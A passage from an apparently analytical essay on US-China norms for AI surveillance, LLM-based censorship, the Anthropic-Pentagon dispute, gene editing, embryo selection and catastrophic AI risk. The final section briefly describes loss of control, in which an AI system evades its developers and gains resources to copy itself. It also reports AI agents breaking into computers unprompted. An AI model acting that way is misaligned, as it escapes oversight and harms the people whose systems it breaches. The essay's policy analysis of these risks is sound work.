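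The data may undercount American sales to autocracies because companies may be less willing to announce them, although the main results were similar when the researchers excluded the United States. They knew the value of only about 5 percent of the deals, so a small pilot project may count as much as a national system.

These figures count export deals but leave out the terms of sale, so they do not show a race to the bottom. Better evidence would be a case of an American company dropping its ban on customers tracking journalists after losing contracts to a Chinese rival.

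A bilateral agreement on exports might also cover little of the market, since companies from 34 other countries made about 72 percent of the deals in these figures. In "smart city" systems, which link cameras and sensors across a city, German companies made 124 deals, compared with 158 for Chinese companies. Drexel rates American and Chinese influence over state power as high. That rating may be right for the chips and AI models that other countries' companies build on, but it looks too high for finished surveillance systems.

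### American technology in Chinese policing

American companies helped build the Chinese system. In September 2025 an Associated Press investigation, based on leaked emails, internal documents and purchasing records, found that IBM, Dell, Cisco and others had sold technology to Chinese police and surveillance companies for years. Police in Xinjiang flagged people for detention using police software that a former IBM partner had based on an IBM product. IBM said it had cut ties with the partner in 2014. The companies that responded said they had followed the law.

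Congress restricted sales of police equipment to China after the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, but the restrictions did not cover most ordinary servers and software. The United States could close gaps like this without China's consent, so sales by American companies are a more promising subject for rules than Chinese policing itself.

### Language models as censors

Older censorship software looks for forbidden words, so people avoid it with jokes and allusions, but a language model can recognize what they mean. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of about 133,000 texts for training a model to find sensitive content. One text used an old idiom, "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter", to suggest that power does not last. Others were complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. The dataset did not show who built it, but its stated purpose was "public opinion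 work", a phrase the Chinese government uses for censorship and propaganda.

Chinese users have also turned to American models. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to debug and promote a tool for monitoring social media. The tool's operators said it sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

Both cases show what people were trying to build, but not how well the tools work, and there is no study of language models comparable to the one on facial recognition. Language models will probably make surveillance cheaper. A police department that needed 50 people to read posts might need only five to check what a model has flagged, and could then afford to cover far more posts.

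### Surveillance in the United States

The same three questions apply to both countries: whether police need a suspect before they search, whether anyone outside the agency must approve the search, and whether the person searched can challenge the result.

American immigration enforcement does poorly on the first two. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that immigration agents had an app called Mobile Fortify, which lets them photograph someone's face on the street and compare it with about 200 million images. According to a government document, people could not refuse the scan, and the government would keep the photos for 15 years, even those of citizens. That year the immigration agency also hired Palantir, for about $30 million, to build software that helps it choose and track people for deportation.

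U.S. agencies can buy data that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But phone apps also collect location data, which brokers sell, and agencies hold that the ruling does not apply to purchases. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require warrants, but the Senate did not take it up.

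People in the United States have better ways to challenge surveillance than people in China. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false match. He sued, and the city agreed in a settlement that its police would not arrest anyone based on a match alone. A Uyghur in Xinjiang has no comparable remedy. Researchers estimate that China detained a million people or more there, and the UN human rights office said in 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

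Both countries restrict companies more readily than police. China's June 2025 rules forbid businesses from making facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity when other methods would work, but leave the police wide discretion. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get consent before collecting face scans, but exempts state and local government.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

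The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about these gaps in American law. Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two exclusions.

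*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives different reasons for the two refusals. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that today's AI is not reliable enough to run them. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Because this is legal, a contract for "all lawful uses" would presumably allow it.

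The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore largely about who decides how Claude is used. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. There is a good case for that position, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a commander needs to know that software will work in an emergency. The case is weaker for domestic surveillance, where the agency that wants the data is also the first to judge, often in secret, whether using it is lawful.

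Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated the company as a danger and the other its product as essential. Anthropic said the Pentagon's last contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the two uses, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

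Hegseth relied on two separate laws, and two courts reached different results. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California threw out the first designation, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had given it no chance to respond first. She found that once the Pentagon had installed Claude, the company could not access it or see how the Pentagon used it. She also noted that the Pentagon had continued to negotiate with Anthropic while treating it as a saboteur, telling it "we are very close here". The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

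On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorized. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

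The two courts' views of the technology are easier to reconcile than their rulings. Anthropic cannot change a copy of Claude already running on a Pentagon system, but it could train new versions to refuse more requests.

The second designation remains in force, so defense contractors still cannot use Claude in the work it covers (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026). The ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. On October 13, the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to it, because the court has reversed three major panel rulings that favored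 the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the request by December 5.

Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that the ruling could discourage AI companies from setting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. A company that expects to lose its defense business over a restriction may never propose one. Still, Anthropic could refuse in public, sue the government and win one of its two cases. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to do any of this, because Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services and the Party controls the courts.

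Neither court was asked whether the government may use AI to monitor Americans on a large scale. Congress could settle much of that question by requiring the government to get a warrant for data it buys, so that the answer no longer depends on one company's contract.

### Limits that need no bilateral deal

Other countries, companies and technical bodies can restrict surveillance even if the United States and China never discuss it. Their influence depends on how much the buyer or seller needs them.

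In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Many poorer countries adopt the agency's standards as policy. Delegates from other countries could propose requiring every system to record who searched for whom and why. This record would help a judge or journalist investigate abuse, but would achieve little in a country where neither can see it.

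**European law.** Since February 2025 the European Union has banned companies from building facial recognition databases by collecting photos indiscriminately from the internet. It also bans police from scanning crowds in real time, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The law exempts national security. It may have less influence abroad than California's car rules had, because a software company can easily switch off a feature only in Europe. European companies have sold surveillance technology to China too. In 2020 Amnesty International identified sellers in France, Sweden and the Netherlands.

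**Export controls.** In October 2019 the United States restricted sales of American technology to 28 Chinese organizations over abuses in Xinjiang, including the camera maker Hikvision and the AI company SenseTime. Both companies survived, helped by their large home market. Controls are probably more effective against a product that only a few countries can make, such as an advanced chip, than against an ordinary camera. The Brookings version of *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* argues that governments should regulate this trade as they do other products that harm people other than the buyer and seller. Under that approach, a German or American exporter would need to show who will use its system and for what.

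**Conditions of sale.** A city that buys cameras can require the supplier to delete images after 30 days and leave out software that sorts people by ethnicity. This works only if the buyer wants limits, and a government buying cameras after a protest probably does not. Sellers can also set conditions, and can enforce them better if they run the service themselves. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Anthropic could not have discovered a similar breach, because it could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude.

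### Sovereignty and narrower agreements

China maintains that how a state governs its people is its own affair. A norm on domestic surveillance would give foreigners a standard for judging the Party, so Xi has a strong reason to reject one. The Trump administration would probably not welcome foreign scrutiny of its immigration agents either.

But sovereignty has not stopped China from accepting general principles. In 2021 it joined the other members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in adopting a recommendation that governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. China did not visibly change its policing as a result of the recommendation, so it seems to object to outside checks rather than to the principles themselves. That makes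 an enforceable norm on domestic surveillance unlikely but leaves room for agreements that do not affect the Party's control.

Fraud is a good candidate for agreement because gangs in Southeast Asia use cloned voices and fake profiles to rob both Chinese and American victims, and neither government gains from protecting the gangs. Both countries also want to keep AI companies from harming children, and their regulators could compare tests of chatbots for young users without discussing politics.

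The United States and China could trade commitments on data security. In 2020 China proposed that states should not carry out mass surveillance of other states or illegally collect data on those states' citizens. Since April 2025 the United States has restricted bulk sales of Americans' health, location and other sensitive data to China. Each government could promise not to buy the phone locations of the other's citizens from data brokers. Both would gain, because such data can reveal where soldiers and officials live. But compliance would be difficult to check, since an intelligence agency could buy the data through a front company.

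Even a narrow agreement can expand surveillance. The UN convention against cybercrime, which China signed in Hanoi in October 2025 and the United States did not, covers online fraud and sexual images of children. It also lets governments ask each other for electronic evidence about any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups fear that governments will use it to pursue critics, since some countries punish criticism that severely. A US-China agreement on fraud would be safer if it listed the crimes it covered and let either government refuse requests it considered political.

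## Bioethics norms: gene editing, embryo selection and military biology

The United States and China both already bar clinics from starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, though they never negotiated this shared rule. Drexel doubts that shared limits will hold. In his CNAS report, he warns of a "race to the bottom in ethical standards" because AI is making genetic engineering easier and he thinks the two governments' values are too far apart for them to cooperate much.

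### What AI adds

A human genome contains about three billion pairs of DNA letters, and most traits depend on many genes. AI models can find patterns in far more DNA than a researcher could study. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, Nvidia and others released in February 2025, learned from almost nine trillion letters of DNA from a wide range of organisms. According to Drexel's essay *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming* in The New Atlantis, Evo 2 can help predict which of a person's mutations are likely to contribute to a disease such as cancer.

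AI also helps design gene-editing tools. The best-known tool, CRISPR, has a guide molecule that finds a chosen stretch of DNA and a protein that cuts it. The protein, which originally came from bacteria, sometimes cuts in the wrong place. Biologists can now train a language model on proteins instead of words and use it to design more precise editors. Origin Genomics, a New York startup, is testing AI-designed editors on cells that carry disease mutations, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026).

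AI has contributed less to ranking embryos. A company reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to get a "polygenic score" for a trait. The estimates of those effects come from statistical studies of hundreds of thousands of people, so progress depends heavily on how many people take part and how well researchers measure the trait.

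The main obstacles to editing embryos remain. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, describes two studies of base editing, a newer form of CRISPR that changes one letter of DNA at a time. Both teams found it less likely than ordinary CRISPR to damage an embryo's chromosomes. But some embryos had the edit in only some of their cells (mosaicism), and both teams found unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA. Mosaicism is hard to rule out because a clinic can test only a few cells, and the others may differ.

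### Four practices with different norms

| Practice | Whom it affects | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a patient's body cells | The patient | Legal after review | Legal after review |
| Editing an embryo for birth | The child and any descendants | A yearly funding law blocks it | A crime since 2021 |
| Choosing among unedited embryos | Which child is born | No federal limit on traits | Medical reasons only |
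| Enhancing soldiers | The soldier, who may not feel free to refuse | No detailed public rules | No detailed public rules |

The two countries differ least over using gene editing to treat patients. Doctors in Philadelphia changed a single letter of DNA in the liver cells of a baby with a rare metabolic disorder, and Chinese hospitals are testing similar treatments. Patients have died in both countries. A 27-year-old man died in an American trial in 2022 after an immune reaction to the virus used to deliver the treatment. Sami (2026), in *Death in Chinese gene-editing trial exposes ethical fault lines*, reports that the death of a six-year-old girl after an experimental brain therapy in Shanghai reopened a debate about how regulators should oversee treatments made for one patient.

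An adult patient can weigh such risks and accept them, but an embryo cannot, and an editing mistake in an embryo can pass to later generations. Support for gene therapy in patients is therefore weak evidence of whether a government would allow edited babies.

### Drexel's case about China

Drexel argues that China has the ability to lead in genetics and the willingness to break Western norms. He says China can compete with the United States for AI talent and has a clear advantage in genetic data. CNAS (2025) adds that China produces more than three times as much high-impact research in synthetic biology. Drexel concedes that American limits on chip exports do little to hold back Chinese AI for genetics. This weakens his fourth premise, because the United States could have much better general AI models than China and still not lead in genetics.

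On willingness, he cites the forced abortions of the one-child policy, the forced sterilization of Uyghur women, and a goal in China's 2021 five-year plan to "improve the quality of the birth population". He also describes a 2019 experiment in which a Chinese laboratory put a human gene for brain development into 11 macaques. Six died, and the researchers reported that the survivors had better cognitive performance.

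China's record of coercion is the most serious part of this case. A government that forced women to end pregnancies might one day force parents to screen embryos. But this would worsen China's treatment of its own people, and Drexel doesn't explain why it would lead the United States to lower its own standards. A country's values can also change. In the twentieth century, US states forcibly sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenics laws that most Americans would now find abhorrent.

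His other evidence is weaker. In Chinese health policy, "quality of the birth population" usually refers to preventing birth defects, which most governments try to do. Scientists elsewhere have also put human brain genes into monkeys. In 2020 a German and Japanese team did so with marmosets but ended the pregnancies before birth for ethical reasons. The Chinese laboratory was less cautious, but its experiment doesn't show that the government plans to enhance people.

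### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. His team had edited embryos for seven couples, resulting in one pregnancy, according to Sixth Tone. The fathers had HIV, and He Jiankui wanted to make the children resistant to it by disabling CCR5, a gene that helps the virus infect cells. The children did not need this, because clinics can already wash sperm to avoid passing on the virus. The editing also failed to give either girl the natural variant known to protect people, and one kept a working copy of the gene.

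Chinese scientists condemned the experiment immediately. In an open letter that appears in Quartz's *More than 100 Chinese scientists have condemned the CRISPR baby experiment*, 122 of them opposed any attempt to edit human embryos without scrutiny of its ethics and safety. *Scientists, officials in China abhor gene editing that geneticist claims* (Shepherd and Ruwitch, 2018) reported that officials also denounced the experiment, and that a hospital linked to the work suggested someone had forged the ethics approval. Foreign scientists were just as critical, but several Americans had known about the plans or the pregnancy without publicly raising concerns.

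In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). By then a third edited baby had been born. The court also convicted two colleagues, finding that all three men had no licence to practice medicine and had deliberately broken the rules "in seeking fame and wealth", according to DW's *China jails scientists for gene-edited babies* (2019).

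#### State policy or weak oversight?

Drexel points out that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the experiment a "splendid triumph" in an article it soon deleted. The praise suggests that some officials valued the scientific first for China before thinking about the ethics, but not that the government had ordered the experiment.

A preliminary investigation by Guangdong province found that He Jiankui had "intentionally dodged supervision" and raised funds himself, according to The Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists Respond to the Case of He Jiankui*. Officials had an obvious motive to blame one man. In February 2019 the American news site STAT reported that documents from his team listed the science ministry, a Shenzhen city agency and his university as funders. However, funding his research would not have meant approving a pregnancy, and no public evidence shows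 that senior leaders knew about one.

The case is therefore much better evidence of weak oversight than of state policy. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited such pregnancies, but they carried no specific criminal penalty, so prosecutors had to charge He Jiankui with practicing medicine illegally. Drexel worries that research will move away from scientists trained in Western institutions and ethics. But He Jiankui trained at Rice and Stanford, according to MIT Technology Review, so a Western education was not enough of a safeguard.

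### Chinese rules since the scandal

If He Jiankui's experiment had started a race to the bottom, China would probably have relaxed its rules, or at least left them alone. Instead it tightened them several times:

- **2021:** A change to the criminal code made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. The penalty is up to three years in prison, or up to seven in especially serious cases.
- **2023:** Four ministries extended ethics review from medical institutions to universities and research institutes, and explicitly included work on embryos, according to South China Morning Post's *China issues ‘most comprehensive’ bioethics rules since gene-edited baby scandal*.
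- **2024:** The science ministry published ethical guidelines for research on human genome editing. They allow laboratory studies of embryos under conditions but rule out, for now, any clinical research that would create edited children.
- **2026:** A regulation on new biomedical technologies took effect on May 1. Researchers must show in laboratory and animal studies that a technique is safe and effective before they try it on people, according to Mondaq's *我国生物安全及人类遗传资源监管合规要点综述（2026版）* (2026).

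These rules still have gaps. Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, warned in 2023 that regulators might miss experiments by private companies. Under the 2026 regulation, a hospital testing its own new technique needs approval from academic and ethics reviewers and must notify the national health authority within five working days. A hospital may therefore face little outside scrutiny before treating its first patient. In the United States, a trial of a new gene therapy cannot start until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has had 30 days to object.

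The United States could use access to its market to encourage stricter Chinese trials. According to a House committee, 48 percent of the novel medicines licensed worldwide in 2025 came from China, up from 5 percent five years earlier. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee wants the FDA to stop considering early trial data from China because, the committee says, nobody can verify patient safety there. Unlike a complete ban, accepting data only from hospitals that let American inspectors in would give Chinese hospitals a reason to raise their standards, much as California's exhaust limits did for carmakers.

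### The American ban and the startups

No federal law makes it a crime to edit an embryo intended for birth, but Congress has blocked the practice since December 2015 through a rider, a condition attached to the FDA's yearly funding. The FDA may not spend money even to acknowledge an application for a trial that involves heritable changes to embryos (Congressional Record, 2025). Under the rider, such an application also counts as never received. Without that provision, the trial could be allowed to proceed if the FDA didn't respond within 30 days.

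The rider expires unless Congress renews it. A stopgap law now funds the government through December 11, 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) continued the previous year's funding under the same conditions, which would include the rider. The House has also passed a full-year bill that keeps it. A lapse therefore seems unlikely, but supporters of embryo editing would only have to persuade Congress to leave out one paragraph, rather than repeal a criminal law.

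The rider does not stop privately funded laboratory research. In 2025 three American startups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were considering editing embryos for pregnancies, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States, under independent ethics review, and is "solely focused on research". By September the company was extracting stem cells from donated embryos to test its gene-editing tools. Tie told NPR she hopes the results will convince Congress to lift the ban.

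The medical case for this research is reasonable. Treating a patient's body cells can cost millions of dollars, while Preventive's co-founder, Lucas Harrington, has estimated that editing an embryo might cost as little as a few thousand. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already test their embryos and choose a healthy one, but some get very few to choose from. One woman who donated embryos to Origin carries a mutation that causes bowel cancer. Several rounds of fertility treatment gave her and her husband one embryo without the mutation, and she miscarried.

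Critics doubt that the companies will limit themselves to preventing disease. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR that their real business is "baby improvement", even if they don't call it that. Tie denies that this is true of Origin. Others fear that clinics will open wherever the rules are weakest. In 2016 a New York doctor using a related technique announced the birth of a boy with DNA from three people, after transferring the embryo to the mother in Mexico to avoid American restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Preventive had looked for countries that might allow its work, including the United Arab Emirates.

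The pressure on the American rule comes from investors and would-be parents. There is no public sign that Congress is considering a change because of China, whose rule is at least as strict.

### What an embryo score can predict

American norms on embryo selection are looser than China's. Orchid Health screens embryos for risks including psychiatric conditions and obesity, and Heliospect Genomics has offered to screen them for intelligence. In 2024 The Guardian reported that Heliospect claimed choosing the best of ten embryos would add more than six IQ points on average.

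A simple formula shows what such a claim requires:

gain = *k* × *r* × 15 ÷ √2

Here *k* is how far the best of several embryos is above their average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. The formula divides by √2 because siblings' scores vary less than those of unrelated people. If a score explains 5 percent of the variance in IQ, *r* is about 0.22, and choosing the best of five embryos gains 2.8 IQ points on average.

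| Share of IQ differences the score explains | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points | 8.4 points |
| 15% | 4.8 points | 6.3 points | 10.3 points |

Heliospect's claim therefore requires a score that explains about 14 percent of the differences. In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the scores available then. Real gains may be smaller than the formula gives, because scores for intelligence partly reflect family background, which siblings share. Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study participants. Within a family, the child with the highest score may well not be the most intelligent.

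For disease, a large relative benefit can be small in absolute terms. If a score explains 7 percent of the variation in susceptibility to schizophrenia, choosing the lowest-risk embryo of five lowers a child's risk from about 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. About 200 families would have to do this to prevent one case.

Drexel thinks selection is a more likely route to designer babies than editing. He expects scientists to learn to make human eggs from skin cells, as they already have with mice, which would let parents choose among a huge number of embryos. Judging by the table, the extra embryos would have a limited effect, since going from ten to 100 increases the gain by only about 60 percent. Better scores would also be necessary, and AI might help improve them.

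A government would gain almost nothing over its rival by allowing parents to select embryos for IQ, so the first condition for a race to the bottom does not hold. Fertility treatment accounted for 2.6 percent of American births in 2023. If all those families had chosen the best of five embryos using a genetic score that explains 5 percent of IQ differences, the average IQ of that year's babies would have risen by less than a tenth of a point. Parents may still compete with one another, and selection could be unfair within a country if only rich families can afford the scores.

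### Military biology and genetic data

American officials and analysts make several claims about Chinese military biotechnology, and the evidence for them varies greatly.

| Claim | Public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| China's military studies genetic protection for soldiers | Chinese military scientists' own research on human cells | Strong for laboratory work |
| China has tested biological enhancement on soldiers | A 2020 statement by John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, without supporting documents | Weak |
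| The genomics company BGI developed a prenatal test with the Chinese army | A 2021 Reuters investigation, which BGI disputed | Fairly strong for joint research |
| The army uses foreign women's genetic data from that test | American warnings about what could happen | Unproven |
| Chinese police collected DNA from people across Xinjiang | Chinese government documents and Human Rights Watch's research | Strong |

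In 2023 Chinese military scientists described putting a gene from the tardigrade, a tiny animal that survives extreme conditions, into human embryonic stem cells. Most of the cells survived a dose of X-rays that would normally kill them. This could one day lead to a treatment for soldiers exposed to radiation, but an experiment on cells in a dish is very far from showing that such a treatment would work in people.

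The United States has pursued a similar goal. In 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a program to protect people against radiation and infections by temporarily changing how active their genes are. The program was not meant to change DNA permanently, which makes it easier to justify. But the two countries' programs are similar enough that each country could see the other's as a threat.

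Claims about BGI often mix evidence of what it has done with fear of what it might do. In the Hudson Institute paper *Pathogen as Policy*, Sobolik quotes the Commerce Department's view that BGI subsidiaries pose a "significant risk of diversion" to military programs. Such a risk can justify trade restrictions, since Chinese law could force BGI to hand over data, but it is not evidence that BGI has done so. BGI denies giving the authorities data from its prenatal test for national security purposes.

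China has the same fear about foreigners. In 2025 customs officers in Guangzhou broke up a network that had smuggled more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women out of the country, according to Global Times' *China issues revised rules on human genetic resources management to strengthen biosecurity*. The revised rules prohibit foreign organizations from collecting human genetic material in China and require government approval for joint research. The American limits on bulk data sales to China also cover genetic data. These measures protect privacy and security, but they make it harder for scientists in the two countries to work together and learn what the other side is doing.

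American defense advisers mainly propose competing with China in biotechnology. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America’s Future?* calls the field "the next battlefield" in that contest. In 2025 the commission, which advises Congress, proposed spending at least $15 billion over five years. It also wanted the Pentagon to define ethical principles for military uses of biotechnology. The United States would give up little by publishing those principles, and Chinese officials would have something specific to answer. The principles could, for example, prohibit ordering soldiers to accept heritable genetic changes. *US-China Rivalry in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* (Biberman 2024) instead argues for sustained diplomacy, partly because the same advances serve peaceful, defensive and offensive purposes.

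### Rules that scientists made

Scientists, rather than diplomats, created most of the international norm against edited babies. In December 2015 the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society held a summit in Washington. The organizers said it would be irresponsible to create edited children until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. At a second summit, in Hong Kong in 2018, He Jiankui defended his experiment and the organizers condemned it.

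That December the leaders of the American and Chinese academies published a joint statement, which the director of the US National Institutes of Health welcomed, according to Michigan Public (2018). In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including several working in China, called for a moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. The Chinese academy did not help organize the third summit, in London in 2023, but Chinese researchers spoke there. The organizers again called heritable editing unacceptable for now.

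In May 2025 three professional and industry groups for cell and gene therapy, two of them American and none Chinese, called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable gene editing. China's formal participation has therefore weakened since 2015, but its rules have not moved away from the scientists' position. Its 2024 guidelines set conditions much like those of the first summit, including proof of safety and broad social agreement. This is evidence against Drexel's view that differing values make shared limits on genetics unlikely, at least for edited babies.

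Scientists can enforce such norms by refusing to publish, fund or hire people who break them. Those penalties work well against a professor who needs grants and a good reputation, but less well against a startup with private investors and paying customers. They did not stop He Jiankui, who hoped success would make him famous.

Governments can impose stronger penalties, but only where their laws apply. In July 2026 Japan made it a crime to implant edited embryos, with penalties taking effect a year later, according to UA.News. Tsutomu Sawai of Hiroshima University called for international coordination as well, because patients may travel to countries with weaker rules.

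Doctors and scientists can travel too. After the Shenzhen case, China banned He Jiankui for life from working in reproductive medicine there, but by 2025 he was planning a laboratory in Austin, Texas. American and Chinese health regulators could tell each other about such bans and require clinics to report any embryos they send abroad. Neither step would reveal military research or require the two governments to agree about enhancement.

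## Catastrophic-risk norms: loss of control, biological weapons and cyberattacks

American and Chinese interests overlap more on catastrophic risk than on war, surveillance or genetics, mainly because the harm could reach both countries wherever it began. An engineered virus released anywhere could kill people in both within weeks, while an edited embryo in one country does little harm to people in the other.

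*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) distinguishes misuse by people from loss of control, in which a system evades its developers and acquires resources on its own to copy itself and gain power. A cyberattack could result from either, since a criminal can use an AI agent to break into a power grid, and an agent can break into computers without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

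### Where the interests part

The two governments' interests probably overlap most on keeping biological weapons from terrorists, since neither would gain from an epidemic. They overlap least on cyberattacks, because each government wants to be able to hack the other. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. An agreement that covered only accidents and criminals would not address Chen's concern, which was about American models that work as intended.

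A limit on models' hacking ability would also keep China behind. Requiring companies to test models for this ability before release would slightly delay companies in both countries, but it would not keep China behind.

Sharing safety research can also help a competitor. For example, developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it both less likely to give harmful advice and more useful to customers.

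### Which research rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, try to separate the safer topics from the riskier ones. They ask whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. They apply these criteria to four areas:

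- **Verification** means ways to prove a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it.
- **Protocols** are written procedures and definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident.
- **Infrastructure** includes shared computers and software for safety research.
- **Evaluations** are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
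|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that verification and protocols suit cooperation between rivals best, but they do not rule out the other two. Evaluations are riskier partly because testers have to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques they use can also improve products. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Testers use this technique, and some developers have since built it into their products.

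These ratings are the researchers' judgments and cover only the risks of cooperation. Protocols rate well largely because they record what both sides already know, so each side may also learn the least from them. They can still be useful. For example, if American and Chinese officials defined "incident" the same way, they would be more likely to use the new incident channel for the same events.

American and Chinese scientists already write AI safety papers together. In 2017 China overtook Britain as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on these papers, and it kept that place through 2022, the last year with complete data. However, most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author. The figures cover openly published papers, so they are weak evidence that the two governments would share anything sensitive.

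### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in what governments and companies had written for domestic readers. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards and companies' reports on their models. Bilingual researchers picked out 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or governance method they covered. Two of them then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion.

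| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems, too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, poor performance in unusual conditions, decisions nobody can explain | Testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses, outside audits, registration, watermarks |
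| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, trial projects, controls on data and computing power |

The United States and China agree most strongly on fairly uncontroversial topics. On dangerous capabilities, documents from both countries mention chemical and biological weapons, but American ones do so more often. A Chinese standards committee included such weapons in a 2024 draft and removed them from a later one. American documents also contain much more about AI that copies itself or evades human control.

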